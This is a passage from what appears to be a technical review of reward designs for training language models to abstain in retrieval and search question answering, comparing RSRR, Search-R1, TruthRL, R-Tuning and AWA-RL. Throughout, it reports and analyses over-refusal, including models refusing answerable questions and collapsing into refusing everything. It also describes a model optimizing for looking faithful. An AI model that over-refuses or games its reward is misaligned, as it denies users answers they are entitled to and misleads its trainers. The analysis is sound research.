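| Accuracy, evidence and distractors | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |
| Wrongful refusals, evidence only | 9.94% | 35.88% | 28.22% |
| Wrongful refusals, evidence and distractors | 16.98% | 46.93% | 36.27% |

(The abstract gives RSRR's relative gain with distractors as 39.8%, but these averages imply about 34%.)

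PPO without the relevance reward has the highest refusal accuracy of the three (first row), but it also refused more than a third of the questions it had the evidence to answer. A model that refused every question would score 100% on refusal accuracy, so the measure is informative only alongside the rate of wrongful refusals. Trust-Score and GRACE's balanced accuracy avoid this problem by counting both answerable and unanswerable questions.

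Each cell in the next table gives two refusal rates for a test set. The first is the percentage of unanswerable questions the model refused, and the second is the percentage of answerable questions it refused when the documents included distractors. A model that can tell the two kinds of question apart has a high first rate and a low second one.

| Test set | Untrained model | PPO without relevance reward | RSRR |
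|---|---|---|---|
| BeerQA | 68.3 / 9.9 | 98.1 / 28.7 | 95.8 / 16.2 |
| BioASQ | 48.3 / 11.6 | 83.4 / 30.1 | 69.9 / 15.5 |
| PubMedQA | 72.3 / 29.2 | 97.5 / 36.8 | 96.2 / 27.8 |
| StrategyQA | 61.7 / 17.2 | 99.4 / 92.1 | 99.3 / 85.6 |

Averaged over the four sets, the gap between the two rates is 45.7 points for the untrained model, 47.7 for PPO without the relevance reward and 54.0 for RSRR. PPO without the relevance reward raised refusal accuracy by 32 points but widened the gap by only 2, while RSRR raised accuracy by 28 points and widened the gap by only 8. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from refusing more questions of both kinds.

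Results also varied widely between test sets, which the average does not show. On BeerQA, the source of the training data, RSRR widened the gap from 58 to 80 points, and it made clear gains on both biomedical sets. On StrategyQA, the gap shrank from 44 to 14 points because the model refused nearly everything. Rajapakse and de Rijke suggest that the documents often do not directly state the evidence for these questions. For instance, to decide whether Aristotle used a laptop, a model has to compare the dates of two things that no document mentions together. A model trained to refuse when it finds no stated answer will often refuse such a question.

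Some of the published StrategyQA figures are inconsistent. PPO without the relevance reward reportedly refuses 92.13% of answerable questions, so it can get at most 7.87% of them right, but its published accuracy is 29.5%. RSRR has the same problem, with 85.58% refused and 34.5% correct. Either at least one of the two measurements is wrong or they used different outputs. Over-refusal on StrategyQA is still likely, because without distractors the two trained models refused 64% and 55% of the questions, and those rates are compatible with their accuracy.

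Rajapakse and de Rijke accept some over-refusal to avoid unsupported answers in fields such as medicine. That is reasonable where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, but it would not justify a model that refuses nine questions in ten regardless of what the documents contain.

### What the relevance reward and the schedule contributed

Adding the relevance reward raised accuracy by 5.9 points with evidence only and by 9.4 points with distractors, but lowered it by 4.3 points when the evidence was missing. The reward also reduced refusals on both kinds of question, as the break-even calculation predicts if relevant reasoning leads to an answer more often.

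On BeerQA with distractors, fewer wrongful refusals explain only part of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 67.8%, while wrongful refusals fell from 28.7% to 16.2%. The remaining replies, which were neither right nor refusals, fell from 21.5% to 16.0%, so the model also made fewer other mistakes. On BioASQ, wrongful refusals fell by more than accuracy rose, so fewer refusals could account for the whole gain.

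The effect of the schedule is unknown because Rajapakse and de Rijke used it in both PPO runs and did not train a model with a constant correctness reward. A good comparison would fix φ at about 6.1, its average over the whole run, so that only the timing differed. A second run at a constant 7 would show whether starting with a lower φ helps. Even without these runs, RSRR provides evidence about the relevance reward and about refusal training in general.

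### Search-R1: a reward for the final answer only

The other experiment builds on *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to run its own searches. The model reasons about the question and writes a search query between two markers. A program runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, inserts the top three passages, and lets the model continue. The model can search again or give its final answer, with a limit of four actions. If it does neither, the program inserts an instruction to rethink.

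Jin and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise. They used no format reward and no learned reward model. They also excluded the retrieved passages from the training update, since the model did not write them. Excluding them raised average accuracy from 34.3% to 43.1%.

In one example, the question was where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model trained by reinforcement learning without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 looked up the fragrance, found that the singer was Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace and answered McComb, Mississippi.

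Jin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested on those two sets and five others. Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO averaged 43.1% across all seven. Ordinary RAG, with a single search, scored 30.4%, reinforcement learning without search scored 27.6%, and rejection sampling with the same search engine scored 34.8%. GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its reward collapsed in longer runs, and it averaged 35.0% from the same starting model.

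Search-R1 gives a refusal a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the agent has no incentive to refuse. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so an agent that overlooks a retrieved passage and guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that reads the passage properly and answers correctly.

### Rewarding the steps between search and answer

Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens by checking three connections in an agent's work:

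- whether each search query follows from the reasoning before it
- whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the retrieved text
- whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning

On HotpotQA, an AI judge found that 81.7% of Search-R1's queries followed from its reasoning, but only 56.4% of its reasoning made proper use of the retrieved text. Its final answer appeared in the preceding reasoning 77.4% of the time. When asked for the title of Louisa Goldman's husband, Search-R1 retrieved a passage saying that the banker Walter Sachs was the son of Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. It then wrote that there was no information about her husband, asked for another search, and answered "partner".

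A format reward made the reasoning much worse. One version of Search-R1 with such a reward scored 43.6% on average, against 43.1% for the original in the same test, but the share of answers that appeared in the preceding reasoning fell from 80.8% to 15.0%. This agent often ran one search after another without discussing the results, until it ran out of turns and had to answer.

Xu and colleagues added two rewards to Search-R1's exact-match reward:

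R = exact match + 0.05 × R(use of retrieved text) + 0.02 × R(answer follows from reasoning)

There is no reward for search queries because the queries were already mostly faithful. The answer reward is a fixed check for whether the answer appears as a string in the last piece of reasoning. The reward for using retrieved text comes from a learned model, Qwen2.5-14B, trained on 24,000 examples labeled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 cases.

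The weights are small so that faithful reasoning can't make up for a wrong answer. When Xu and colleagues raised them above 0.05, performance fell because the model optimized for looking faithful. They used PPO, which does not rescale rewards within a group. Small weights might not work the same way with GRPO, which does rescale them and can turn small differences in reward into full-sized advantages, as with ATTRICITE's partial-credit bonus.

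### Faithfulness from the start or after a delay

In preliminary runs, Xu and colleagues applied the faithfulness rewards from the first training update. Faithfulness improved substantially, but accuracy fell slightly below Search-R1's. The model also stayed closer to its starting point and produced less varied output than when the rewards were introduced later. Xu and colleagues suspect that the early rewards discouraged the model from trying different ways to search and reason, so it learned to satisfy the faithfulness checks but was less able to find answers.

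They therefore set both faithfulness weights to zero for the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then raised them linearly to their full values over the next half epoch and kept them there. The table gives averages over the seven test sets for agents trained on this schedule, with Search-R1 for comparison.

| Training | Accuracy | Uses retrieved text | Answer follows from reasoning |
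|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, exact match only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| With reward for using retrieved text | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| With reward for answer following | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| With both rewards | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

The reward for using retrieved text accounted for nearly all of the effect. Adding the answer reward to it changed each of the three averages by at most half a point.

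The gain in use of retrieved text may be overstated, because Xu and colleagues used the same learned model for training and for this evaluation. The last column gives better evidence. The share of answers that followed from the reasoning rose by six points even when training did not reward it. That improvement came from the harder questions, which need several facts, and the share fell on two of the three sets of simpler questions.

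With both rewards, accuracy rises by 1.4 points, not much more than the usual difference of about a point between repeated runs. For the agent rewarded only for using retrieved text, about two thirds of the total gain came from two of the seven sets: 2Wiki, where accuracy rose from 38.1% to 42.3%, and Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. The 2Wiki results are mixed evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that more faithful reasoning leads to more right answers. Answers followed from the reasoning much more often, but use of the retrieved text hardly changed, from 34.9% to 35.4%. The version of Search-R1 with the format reward also reached 41.3% accuracy on 2Wiki, with far less faithful reasoning.

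This is still better evidence for a schedule than RSRR offers, since Xu and colleagues tried training without one. If the preliminary runs used the same weights, the delay raised accuracy by slightly more than the 1.4 points by which the final agent beat Search-R1. The benefit was in accuracy because faithfulness also improved substantially without the delay. In Ground-GRPO, by contrast, staging mainly improved refusal, the behaviour that the second stage introduced.

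## TruthRL: scoring a refusal between a right and a wrong answer

Search-R1 gives a refusal the same reward as a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They released the work in September 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) traces three-valued rewards for question answering to a 2019 paper. TruthRL has no stages and no schedule, so it shows how well a very simple combined objective can work.

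### Why scoring only accuracy rewards guessing

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue for scoring refusals and errors differently. A benchmark that measures accuracy scores a refusal zero, the same as a wrong answer, so the best strategy is always to guess, as in an exam without negative marking.

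Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks grade this way. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors.

They also tried a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of 2025. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Both errors and accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer choosing by accuracy would keep the version that makes more errors.

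### The judge checks the answer, not the evidence

TruthRL rewards only correctness, with no citation reward and no check of the answer against the documents. The prompt instructs the model to use the references "or your own knowledge", so an answer from memory can earn the full reward. If a model is asked when the Eiffel Tower opened and has only the documents about the foundations and the painting, TruthRL gives it 1 for answering 15 May 1889 and 0 for refusing, whereas Ground-GRPO rewards the refusal.

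Another language model judges correctness by comparing each answer with the reference answer. In one published example, the question is how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year, and the reference answer is that she never has. The answering model found no document that settled the question, but it answered 0 because it saw no evidence of a win. The judge marked this as right, although by the strict standard of grounding the model should have refused.

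When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with a fixed rule during training, the model learned to refuse almost every question. On CRAG, a set of factual questions with up to 50 web pages each, 3.6% of its replies were wrong and, by the published scores, none were right. The rule probably rejected right answers in unexpected wording, such as "0" for "never". A rejected answer earns −1, less than a refusal. Exact match does less harm in Search-R1 because a rejected answer there earns 0, the same as a refusal.

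The choice among capable judges mattered much less. Wei and colleagues measure success by a truthfulness score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On CRAG, the trained model scored 37.2 with Llama3.3-70B as the judge, 35.6 with Qwen2.5-72B and 39.7 with Gemma3-27B.

### When GRPO encourages a refusal

Wei and colleagues explain why the middle value matters using a group of two replies to the same question, one refusal and one wrong answer. A binary reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so both replies get −1 and both have an advantage of 0. TruthRL's ternary reward gives the refusal 0 and the wrong answer −1. These rewards have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the refusal has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1.

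The table gives the advantage of a single refusal in this group and in four others that contain a right answer.

| Other replies in the group | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong | 0 | +1 |
| One right | −1 | −1 |
| One right, one wrong | −0.71 | 0 |
| One right, two wrong | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Two right, one wrong | −1 | −0.30 |

With the binary reward, a refusal never has a positive advantage, so training can only make refusals rarer. With the ternary reward, a refusal earns 0. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that the group's mean is then the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group, so a refusal has a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber right ones. Wei and colleagues say that any group with a refusal and at least one right answer discourages refusing, but the fourth row is an exception.

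The break-even rule likewise puts the threshold at one half, and dividing by the standard deviation leaves it there, as Che and colleagues note.

### Results with retrieval

Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, using 656 questions according to Pan and colleagues, and tested on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and Musique. The table shows results for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct with retrieved documents, as percentages of all questions. The refusal rates are calculated from the other two figures.

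| Training | CRAG: right | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: refused | Average: right | Average: wrong | Average: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| SFT | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0 | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

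On CRAG, the ternary reward cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. SFT on the reference answers and GRPO with the binary reward both eliminated refusals, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. Averaged over the four test sets, the ternary reward led to 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the binary reward.

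The model trained with the ternary reward refused 37% of the questions and got 44.4% of all questions right. If the model trained with the binary reward had refused the same share at random, it would have got 33% right, so the ternary model's refusals were far from random.

The gain in accuracy depended on the model and retrieval. With documents, the ternary reward lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 38.6% to 37.6%, while wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6%. Without documents, accuracy fell from 32.1% to 31.0% for Llama and from 22.7% to 18.6% for Qwen.

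Wei and colleagues conclude that their model abstains only when it lacks knowledge. Their main evidence is a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. TruthRL refused 84.5% of these and got the rest wrong, while the SFT and binary-reward models got nearly all of them wrong. But this set can't be used to detect over-refusal, because hardly any model can answer its questions. On CRAG as a whole, training the same starting model with the binary reward produced 3.7 points more right answers, so TruthRL must have missed at least that many questions that the model could have learned to answer.

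### R-Tuning: teaching "I don't know" by example

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) is the main supervised alternative. They observe that ordinary fine-tuning makes a model answer every training question, including those it knows nothing about, and so teaches it to guess. They first have the model answer all the training questions from memory. If its answer matches the reference, they append "I am sure" to the reference answer, and otherwise "I am unsure". They then fine-tune the model on these examples. A variant replaces the answer to an unknown question with an expression of uncertainty.

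Zhang and colleagues found that the skill carries over to new material. Models trained on five datasets at once also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably on a sixth dataset than models given ordinary fine-tuning.

Wei and colleagues used the replacement variant of R-Tuning but changed the test for unknown questions. They sampled 256 answers to each question and relabeled it "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. A question the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one correct sample, so R-Tuning would usually train the model to answer it. The ternary reward favors refusing any question with a chance of success below 50%. The comparison is therefore unfair to R-Tuning, and labels based on a 50% success rate would have matched the reward better.

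KARL gives a closer comparison of R-Tuning and the ternary reward, because the two led to similar refusal rates. Gao and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions without documents. With R-Tuning, the model refused 56.8% of the questions, answered 24.8% correctly and got 18.4% wrong. With the ternary reward, it refused 53.6%, answered 34.9% correctly and got 11.5% wrong, so it was better at choosing which questions to refuse.

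R-Tuning also did badly on an unfamiliar task in Wei and colleagues' tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, their R-Tuning model refused 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while the untrained model solved 83.0% and TruthRL solved 84.6%. Ordinary SFT never refused but solved only 16.3%, so refusal is not the only cause of R-Tuning's low score. Both supervised methods trained the model on answers without reasoning, which probably made it less likely to work through a problem before answering.

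Rejection sampling avoids that problem because it trains the model on its own reasoning. It selects a trace that reaches the right answer or, for an unknown question, ends in "I don't know". With documents, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average truthfulness score from −7.9 to 11.0, more than half the way to TruthRL's 23.1. For Llama, it raised the score only from −16.4 to −15.8, compared with 25.6 for TruthRL.

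DPO did somewhat better for Llama, at −10.1. Wei and colleagues then built new pairs from the updated model and repeated the training. The score rose to 12.6 after three rounds but fell to −2.0 after the fourth.

### MuSiQue: refusing two questions in three

On Musique, the Llama model trained with the ternary reward refused 69.1% of the questions, got 15.0% right and got 15.9% wrong. Its truthfulness score was −0.9, slightly below the 0 that a model would get by refusing every question, but far above the untrained model's −60.5. The untrained model got 12.5% right and 73.0% wrong.

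The binary reward produced 26.1% right answers and 73.7% wrong ones on the same questions. The ternary reward produced 11 fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Wei and colleagues do not label which questions the retrieved documents could answer, so the number of wrongful refusals is unknown. Some of the binary model's extra right answers may have been lucky guesses.

Only about half of the trained model's attempted answers were right. A model that answers only when its chance of success exceeds one half should do better, though. The model was trained on CRAG, so it may have been too confident about questions that need several steps.

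### The same reward can silence a model

The same reward led to much more refusal in Gao and colleagues' experiment than in Wei and colleagues'. Without documents, Llama refused 54% of Natural Questions in Gao and colleagues' experiment and 25% in Wei and colleagues'. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 83% and 52%. When Gao and colleagues used the same batch size as Wei and colleagues, 64, Llama soon refused every question.

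Che and colleagues show that learning to refuse hard questions can spread to easy ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of both, with a penalty for errors and no reward for abstaining. On 500 easy questions, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates. It still got at least 94% of them right when forced to answer, so it had not lost the knowledge. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

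Their theory predicts this collapse only if answering every question would lose points on average. They suggest that retrieval may have prevented such a loss in TruthRL. With documents, the untrained Llama model did give more right answers (48.8%) than wrong ones (43.5%) on CRAG.

KARL addresses this problem by training in stages. Its reward for refusing depends on whether any sampled answer is right. With that reward throughout, Llama got 36.0% of Natural Questions right and 14.0% wrong. When a first stage rewarded only right answers on half of its data, Llama got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong. But when the first stage rewarded only right answers on all of its data, the model stopped refusing and never started again, because the second stage had no refusals to reinforce. The same may have happened to some models under Ground-GRPO.

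### Extra credit for refusals and for reasoning

Wei and colleagues also tried several additions to the reward, one of which uses the labels from the 256 sampled answers. On a question labeled unknown, a refusal earns 1 and any other reply earns −1. Adding this to the binary reward raised Llama's average truthfulness score from 4.5 to 11.7, but adding it to the ternary reward lowered the score from 25.6 to 23.2.

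TruthRL attributes the loss to the fixed labels, which do not keep up with what the model learns. GRPO makes the problem worse. In a group with only refusals and wrong answers, rewards of 1 and −1 give exactly the same advantages as 0 and −1, so the extra credit for refusals has no effect. The variant changes the advantages only when the model finds a right answer to a question labeled unknown. That answer then earns −1 instead of 1, so the variant can only discourage new right answers. With the binary reward, the variant helps because refusals and wrong answers otherwise earn the same.

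The other addition was a reward for reasoning, based on whether an AI judge finds that the reasoning gives precise information for answering the question. Before training, the judge approved the reasoning behind 92% of right answers, 12.1% of wrong ones and none of the refusals. Its verdict is therefore largely a second measure of correctness.

Wei and colleagues combined this score with the ternary reward in three ways and tested them on CRAG. Adding half of the reasoning score raised the share of approved reasoning from 56.6% to 59.1% but lowered truthfulness from 37.2 to 36.1. Both measures fell when a right answer earned credit only if its reasoning passed. They also fell when the ternary reward was multiplied by 1 plus the reasoning score, which raises the penalty for a wrong answer with good reasoning from 1 point to 2. The losses in truthfulness are small enough to be chance, but none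 of the three methods improved it.

### Who should set the cost of a wrong answer?

TruthRL's values imply that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. Wei and colleagues defend the value of 0 for refusals by comparing it with −0.5 and 0.5, which correspond to break-even probabilities of 25% and 75%. The last three columns of the table show each model's score on CRAG when a right answer counts as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal as −0.5, 0 or 0.5.

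| Reward for refusing | Right | Wrong | Refused | Refusal counts −0.5 | Refusal counts 0 | Refusal counts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

Wei and colleagues conclude from the middle score that a neutral reward for refusing is best, but that score is the average ternary reward, so it favors the model trained with that reward. If a refusal is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a refusal reward of 0.5 does better. A reward for refusing also needs a penalty for refusing answerable questions. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), removing this penalty made accuracy on those questions drop sharply.

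On the four-dataset averages, the binary reward is better only if a wrong answer does less than 27% as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for someone who checks every answer anyway, but not for a medical service.

Kalai and colleagues argue that no single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than giving the wrong load limit for an elevator. They note that scoring right answers 1 and wrong ones −1, with its 50% confidence threshold for answering, is "not uniformly appropriate". They propose stating the penalty in the prompt, which would let the person asking set it.

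Training a model to follow a stated penalty is difficult, however. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites one experiment in which reinforcement learning left the model's decisions insensitive to the threshold in the prompt, and another in which a single model responded only weakly to the stated penalty. Even a fixed penalty may not produce the intended threshold on each question. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K with a penalty that made answering worthwhile only above 90% accuracy. The model then abstained even on problems it had always solved before training.

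Che and colleagues would take the decision out of training. Their model answers every question and also produces a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

R = 2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term rewards confidence that matches accuracy, so the operator can set or change the threshold without retraining, as with GopherCite. The separate reward for correctness is needed because, without it, a model with a 40% chance of being right would score 0.76 on average by reporting 40% confidence, but could score 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

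With this method, Qwen2.5-7B answered 98% of the easy questions in a single run, with 94% accuracy. The model had no retrieved documents, and the researchers used a separate probe to read its confidence from its internal state. They did not test whether the model could state a reliable confidence in words.

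## AWA-RL: refusal rewards for search agents

TruthRL's model receives its documents before it decides whether to answer. A search agent, such as Search-R1, chooses what to look up, so its evidence depends partly on its own queries. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent to refuse, using abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL). The reward for refusing a question depends on how often the model could already answer it.

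### Why refusing is harder to train in a search agent

When the documents are fixed, a trainer can label each question answerable or unanswerable before training starts. This doesn't work for a search agent, because the documents it finds depend on its queries. If an agent is asked when the Eiffel Tower opened and searches for the tower's paint, it may find only the document about painting. It should refuse on that evidence, even though another query would have found the date. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that the limit of what an agent can answer is hard to measure because it depends on the agent's planning, search results and reasoning together.

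In one published AWA-RL example, the agent had to identify a Chinese city from a chain of clues and say how many miles of highway it has. After six searches, the agent settled on Nanjing. It had found the city's highway density but not the total length, so it refused to answer. Zhang and colleagues call this refusal well justified, although a better query might have found the number.

Refusing is also much easier than searching. A right answer may take four successful searches, while a refusal takes none, so a reward for refusing can teach the agent to give up early. Without such a reward, refusals become much rarer. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) removed the supporting passages for a set of questions from a copy of Wikipedia. Qwen2.5-7B at first refused 47% of these questions. After 100 updates with Search-R1's reward, it refused between 3% and 14% in three runs.

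### Refusal examples, unanswerable questions and fixed rewards

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 5,000 questions from 2Wiki and Musique, sampling 16 replies per question. They left out questions that the model always or never answered correctly in a trial. The agent searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, receives five passages per query and can take up to 20 turns. It may reply "not enough information" instead of answering.

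Each AWA-RL experiment was run with and without a supervised start, in which the model first learned to copy 5,000 successful searches by gpt-oss-120b. The test sets were HotpotQA, 2Wiki and Musique. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct.

They first tried adding refusals to the supervised examples, without reinforcement learning. When refusals made up 10%, 20% and 30% of the examples, the model refused 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of the test questions, so tripling the refusals in training did not make it refuse more often. But the refusals were well chosen. When 10% of the training examples were refusals, accuracy fell only from 53.0% to 52.5%, while precision rose from 53.0% to 59.3%.

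The next table shows two simple ways to teach refusal by reinforcement learning. One mixes unanswerable questions into the training set. The other gives a fixed reward for any refusal, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dashes mark combinations that Zhang and colleagues did not report.

| Training | No supervised start: refused | No supervised start: accuracy | Supervised start: refused | Supervised start: accuracy |
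|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unanswerable questions | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% unanswerable | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% unanswerable | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% unanswerable | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |
| Refusal earns 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| Refusal earns 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | – | – |
| Refusal earns 0.1 | 99.9% | 0% | – | – |
| Refusal earns 0.2 | 92.1% | 0% | 23.9% | 48.8% |
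| Refusal earns 0.4 | – | – | 33.8% | 46.9% |
| Refusal earns 0.6 | – | – | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| Refusal earns 0.8 | – | – | 44.1% | 42.6% |

After training on the same unanswerable questions, one model refused more than half of the test questions, while the other still answered nearly all of them. The second model's supervised start probably explains the difference, because all of its examples were successful searches. After that stage, the model refused none of the test questions, so GRPO had few refusals to reinforce. A model without this supervised training gives GRPO many more. In a small test by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 18.75% of questions when the prompt allowed it.

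Supervised training before reinforcement learning can also include examples of refusals. Yang and colleagues used 3,582 examples, of which 246 were refusals made after at least three searches. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.0% of the questions whose evidence was missing. It refused 24.7% of them after supervised training and 52.5% after reinforcement learning, but after reinforcement learning it also refused 25.0% of the questions whose evidence was available.

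With the supervised start, fixed refusal rewards raised precision but lowered accuracy. Precision rose from 55.9% with no refusal reward to 75.0% with a reward of 0.6. Raising the reward to 0.8 changed little. By the break-even rule, a model trained with that reward should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right, but only 74.7% of its answers were right.

### Why a reward of 0.05 can end in total refusal

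Without the supervised start, a refusal reward of 0.05 made the model refuse every question. The break-even rule predicts that it would answer instead, because answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right exceeds 5%. When refusals earned nothing, the same model learned to answer 49.3% of the questions correctly, so refusing everything earned about a tenth of the reward it could have earned by answering.

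GRPO's division by the standard deviation is probably part of the cause. Yang and colleagues prove that in a group containing only refusals and wrong answers, the advantages do not depend on how much more reward a refusal earns than a wrong answer. With one refusal and fifteen wrong answers, the refusal gets an advantage of +3.87 whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.95. When the group also contains a few right answers, the refusal's advantage is usually negative and much smaller in magnitude.

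Averaging over the possible groups gives the threshold that this training applies. With one refusal among sixteen replies and a refusal reward of 0.05, the refusal's average advantage is positive if each answer has less than about a 16% chance of being right. With twelve refusals, the threshold is about 25%, and with fifteen it is 50%, the limit that Che and colleagues derived for groups with a single answer. So the more often the model refuses a question, the higher its chance of being right must be before training favors answering.

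The model would therefore refuse hard questions first, and refusal could then spread to easy ones, as it did in Che and colleagues' experiments without retrieval. Learning stops once every reply is a refusal, although *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that loss and accuracy curves can still look stable. Zhang and colleagues had also removed the KL penalty.

This account is plausible but unproven. Che and colleagues' theorem about collapse does not apply if the model can answer even a tenth of the questions, because answering everything then earns more than refusing. The untrained model might have started below that level if it often got the output format wrong, since a badly formatted answer could count as wrong. The supervised start would have fixed the formatting too. Zhang and colleagues do not report the untrained model's accuracy with their prompt.

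The best evidence for the role of the standard deviation comes from Yang and colleagues. They used a penalty of 0.1 for wrong answers and a reward of 0 for refusals, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being correct is above 9%. With ordinary GRPO, the model refused 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 updates. When they subtracted the group's mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation, the refusal rate on questions with missing evidence rose gradually from 31.3% to 44.9% as the penalty rose from 0 to 0.2.

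A fixed reward for refusing does not always teach a model to refuse every question, even with the division. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a reward of 0.5 for every refusal and no supervised training beforehand, and it refused 53.1% of the test questions. Their reward also gives partial credit to wrong answers that share characters with the reference answer, which may have reduced the advantage of refusing.

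### A different refusal reward for each question

AWA-RL also gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Before this training, Zhang and colleagues estimate p, the model's success rate on each training question, by having it attempt the question. The reward for refusing is then

r = 1 − p^γ − correction

Estimates below 0.05 count as 0.05, to cap the reward for refusing very hard questions. The exponent γ, called the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. A smaller γ lowers the refusal reward, which encourages answering. For a question the model gets right a quarter of the time, refusing earns 0.75 at γ = 1 but only 0.24 at γ = 0.2, before the correction.

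A right answer gets a reward of 1 whatever γ is, so the average reward for answering is p. Without the correction, answering therefore has a higher average reward than refusing when p + p^γ exceeds 1. The break-even probability is 50% at γ = 1 and about 24.5% at γ = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the refusal reward with p^γ, as if that were the average reward for answering, which would put the threshold for γ = 0.2 too low, at 3%.

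The correction depends on how far the model's refusal rate across the batch is from the expected rate, which is the average of 1 − p^γ over the batch's questions. If the model refuses more often than expected, every refusal reward moves a fraction of the way toward −1. That fraction is the excess refusal rate divided by the largest possible excess. If the model refuses less often than expected, the rewards move toward +1 in the same way.

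Suppose γ is 0.2, the expected refusal rate is 20% and the model refuses 36% of the time. The excess is 16 percentage points out of a possible 80, or one fifth. For the question with p = 0.25, the refusal reward moves a fifth of the way from 0.24 to −1, to about 0, which is the same as the reward for a wrong answer. If the model refuses 10% of the time, the reward moves halfway from 0.24 to +1, to 0.62. Zhang and colleagues smooth the excess over successive updates and round it, so that random variation between batches does not keep changing the reward.

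The correction probably prevents the collapse. In a group without right answers, lowering the refusal reward from 0.2 to 0.05 makes no difference, but making it negative does, because a refusal then scores worse than a wrong answer. In this example, the refusal reward turns negative once the model refuses more than about 36% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested neither the correction with a fixed reward nor the question-specific reward without the correction, so the contribution of each is unknown.

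### Results

The table gives the results for each γ, with the break-even probability before the correction. The last row repeats the results of the runs in which a refusal earned 0.

| γ | Break-even | Supervised start: accuracy | Refused | Precision | No supervised start: accuracy | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% | 32.2% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
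| 0.5 | 38% | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% | 38.1% | 39.5% | 60.5% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% | 44.1% | 26.9% | 58.1% |
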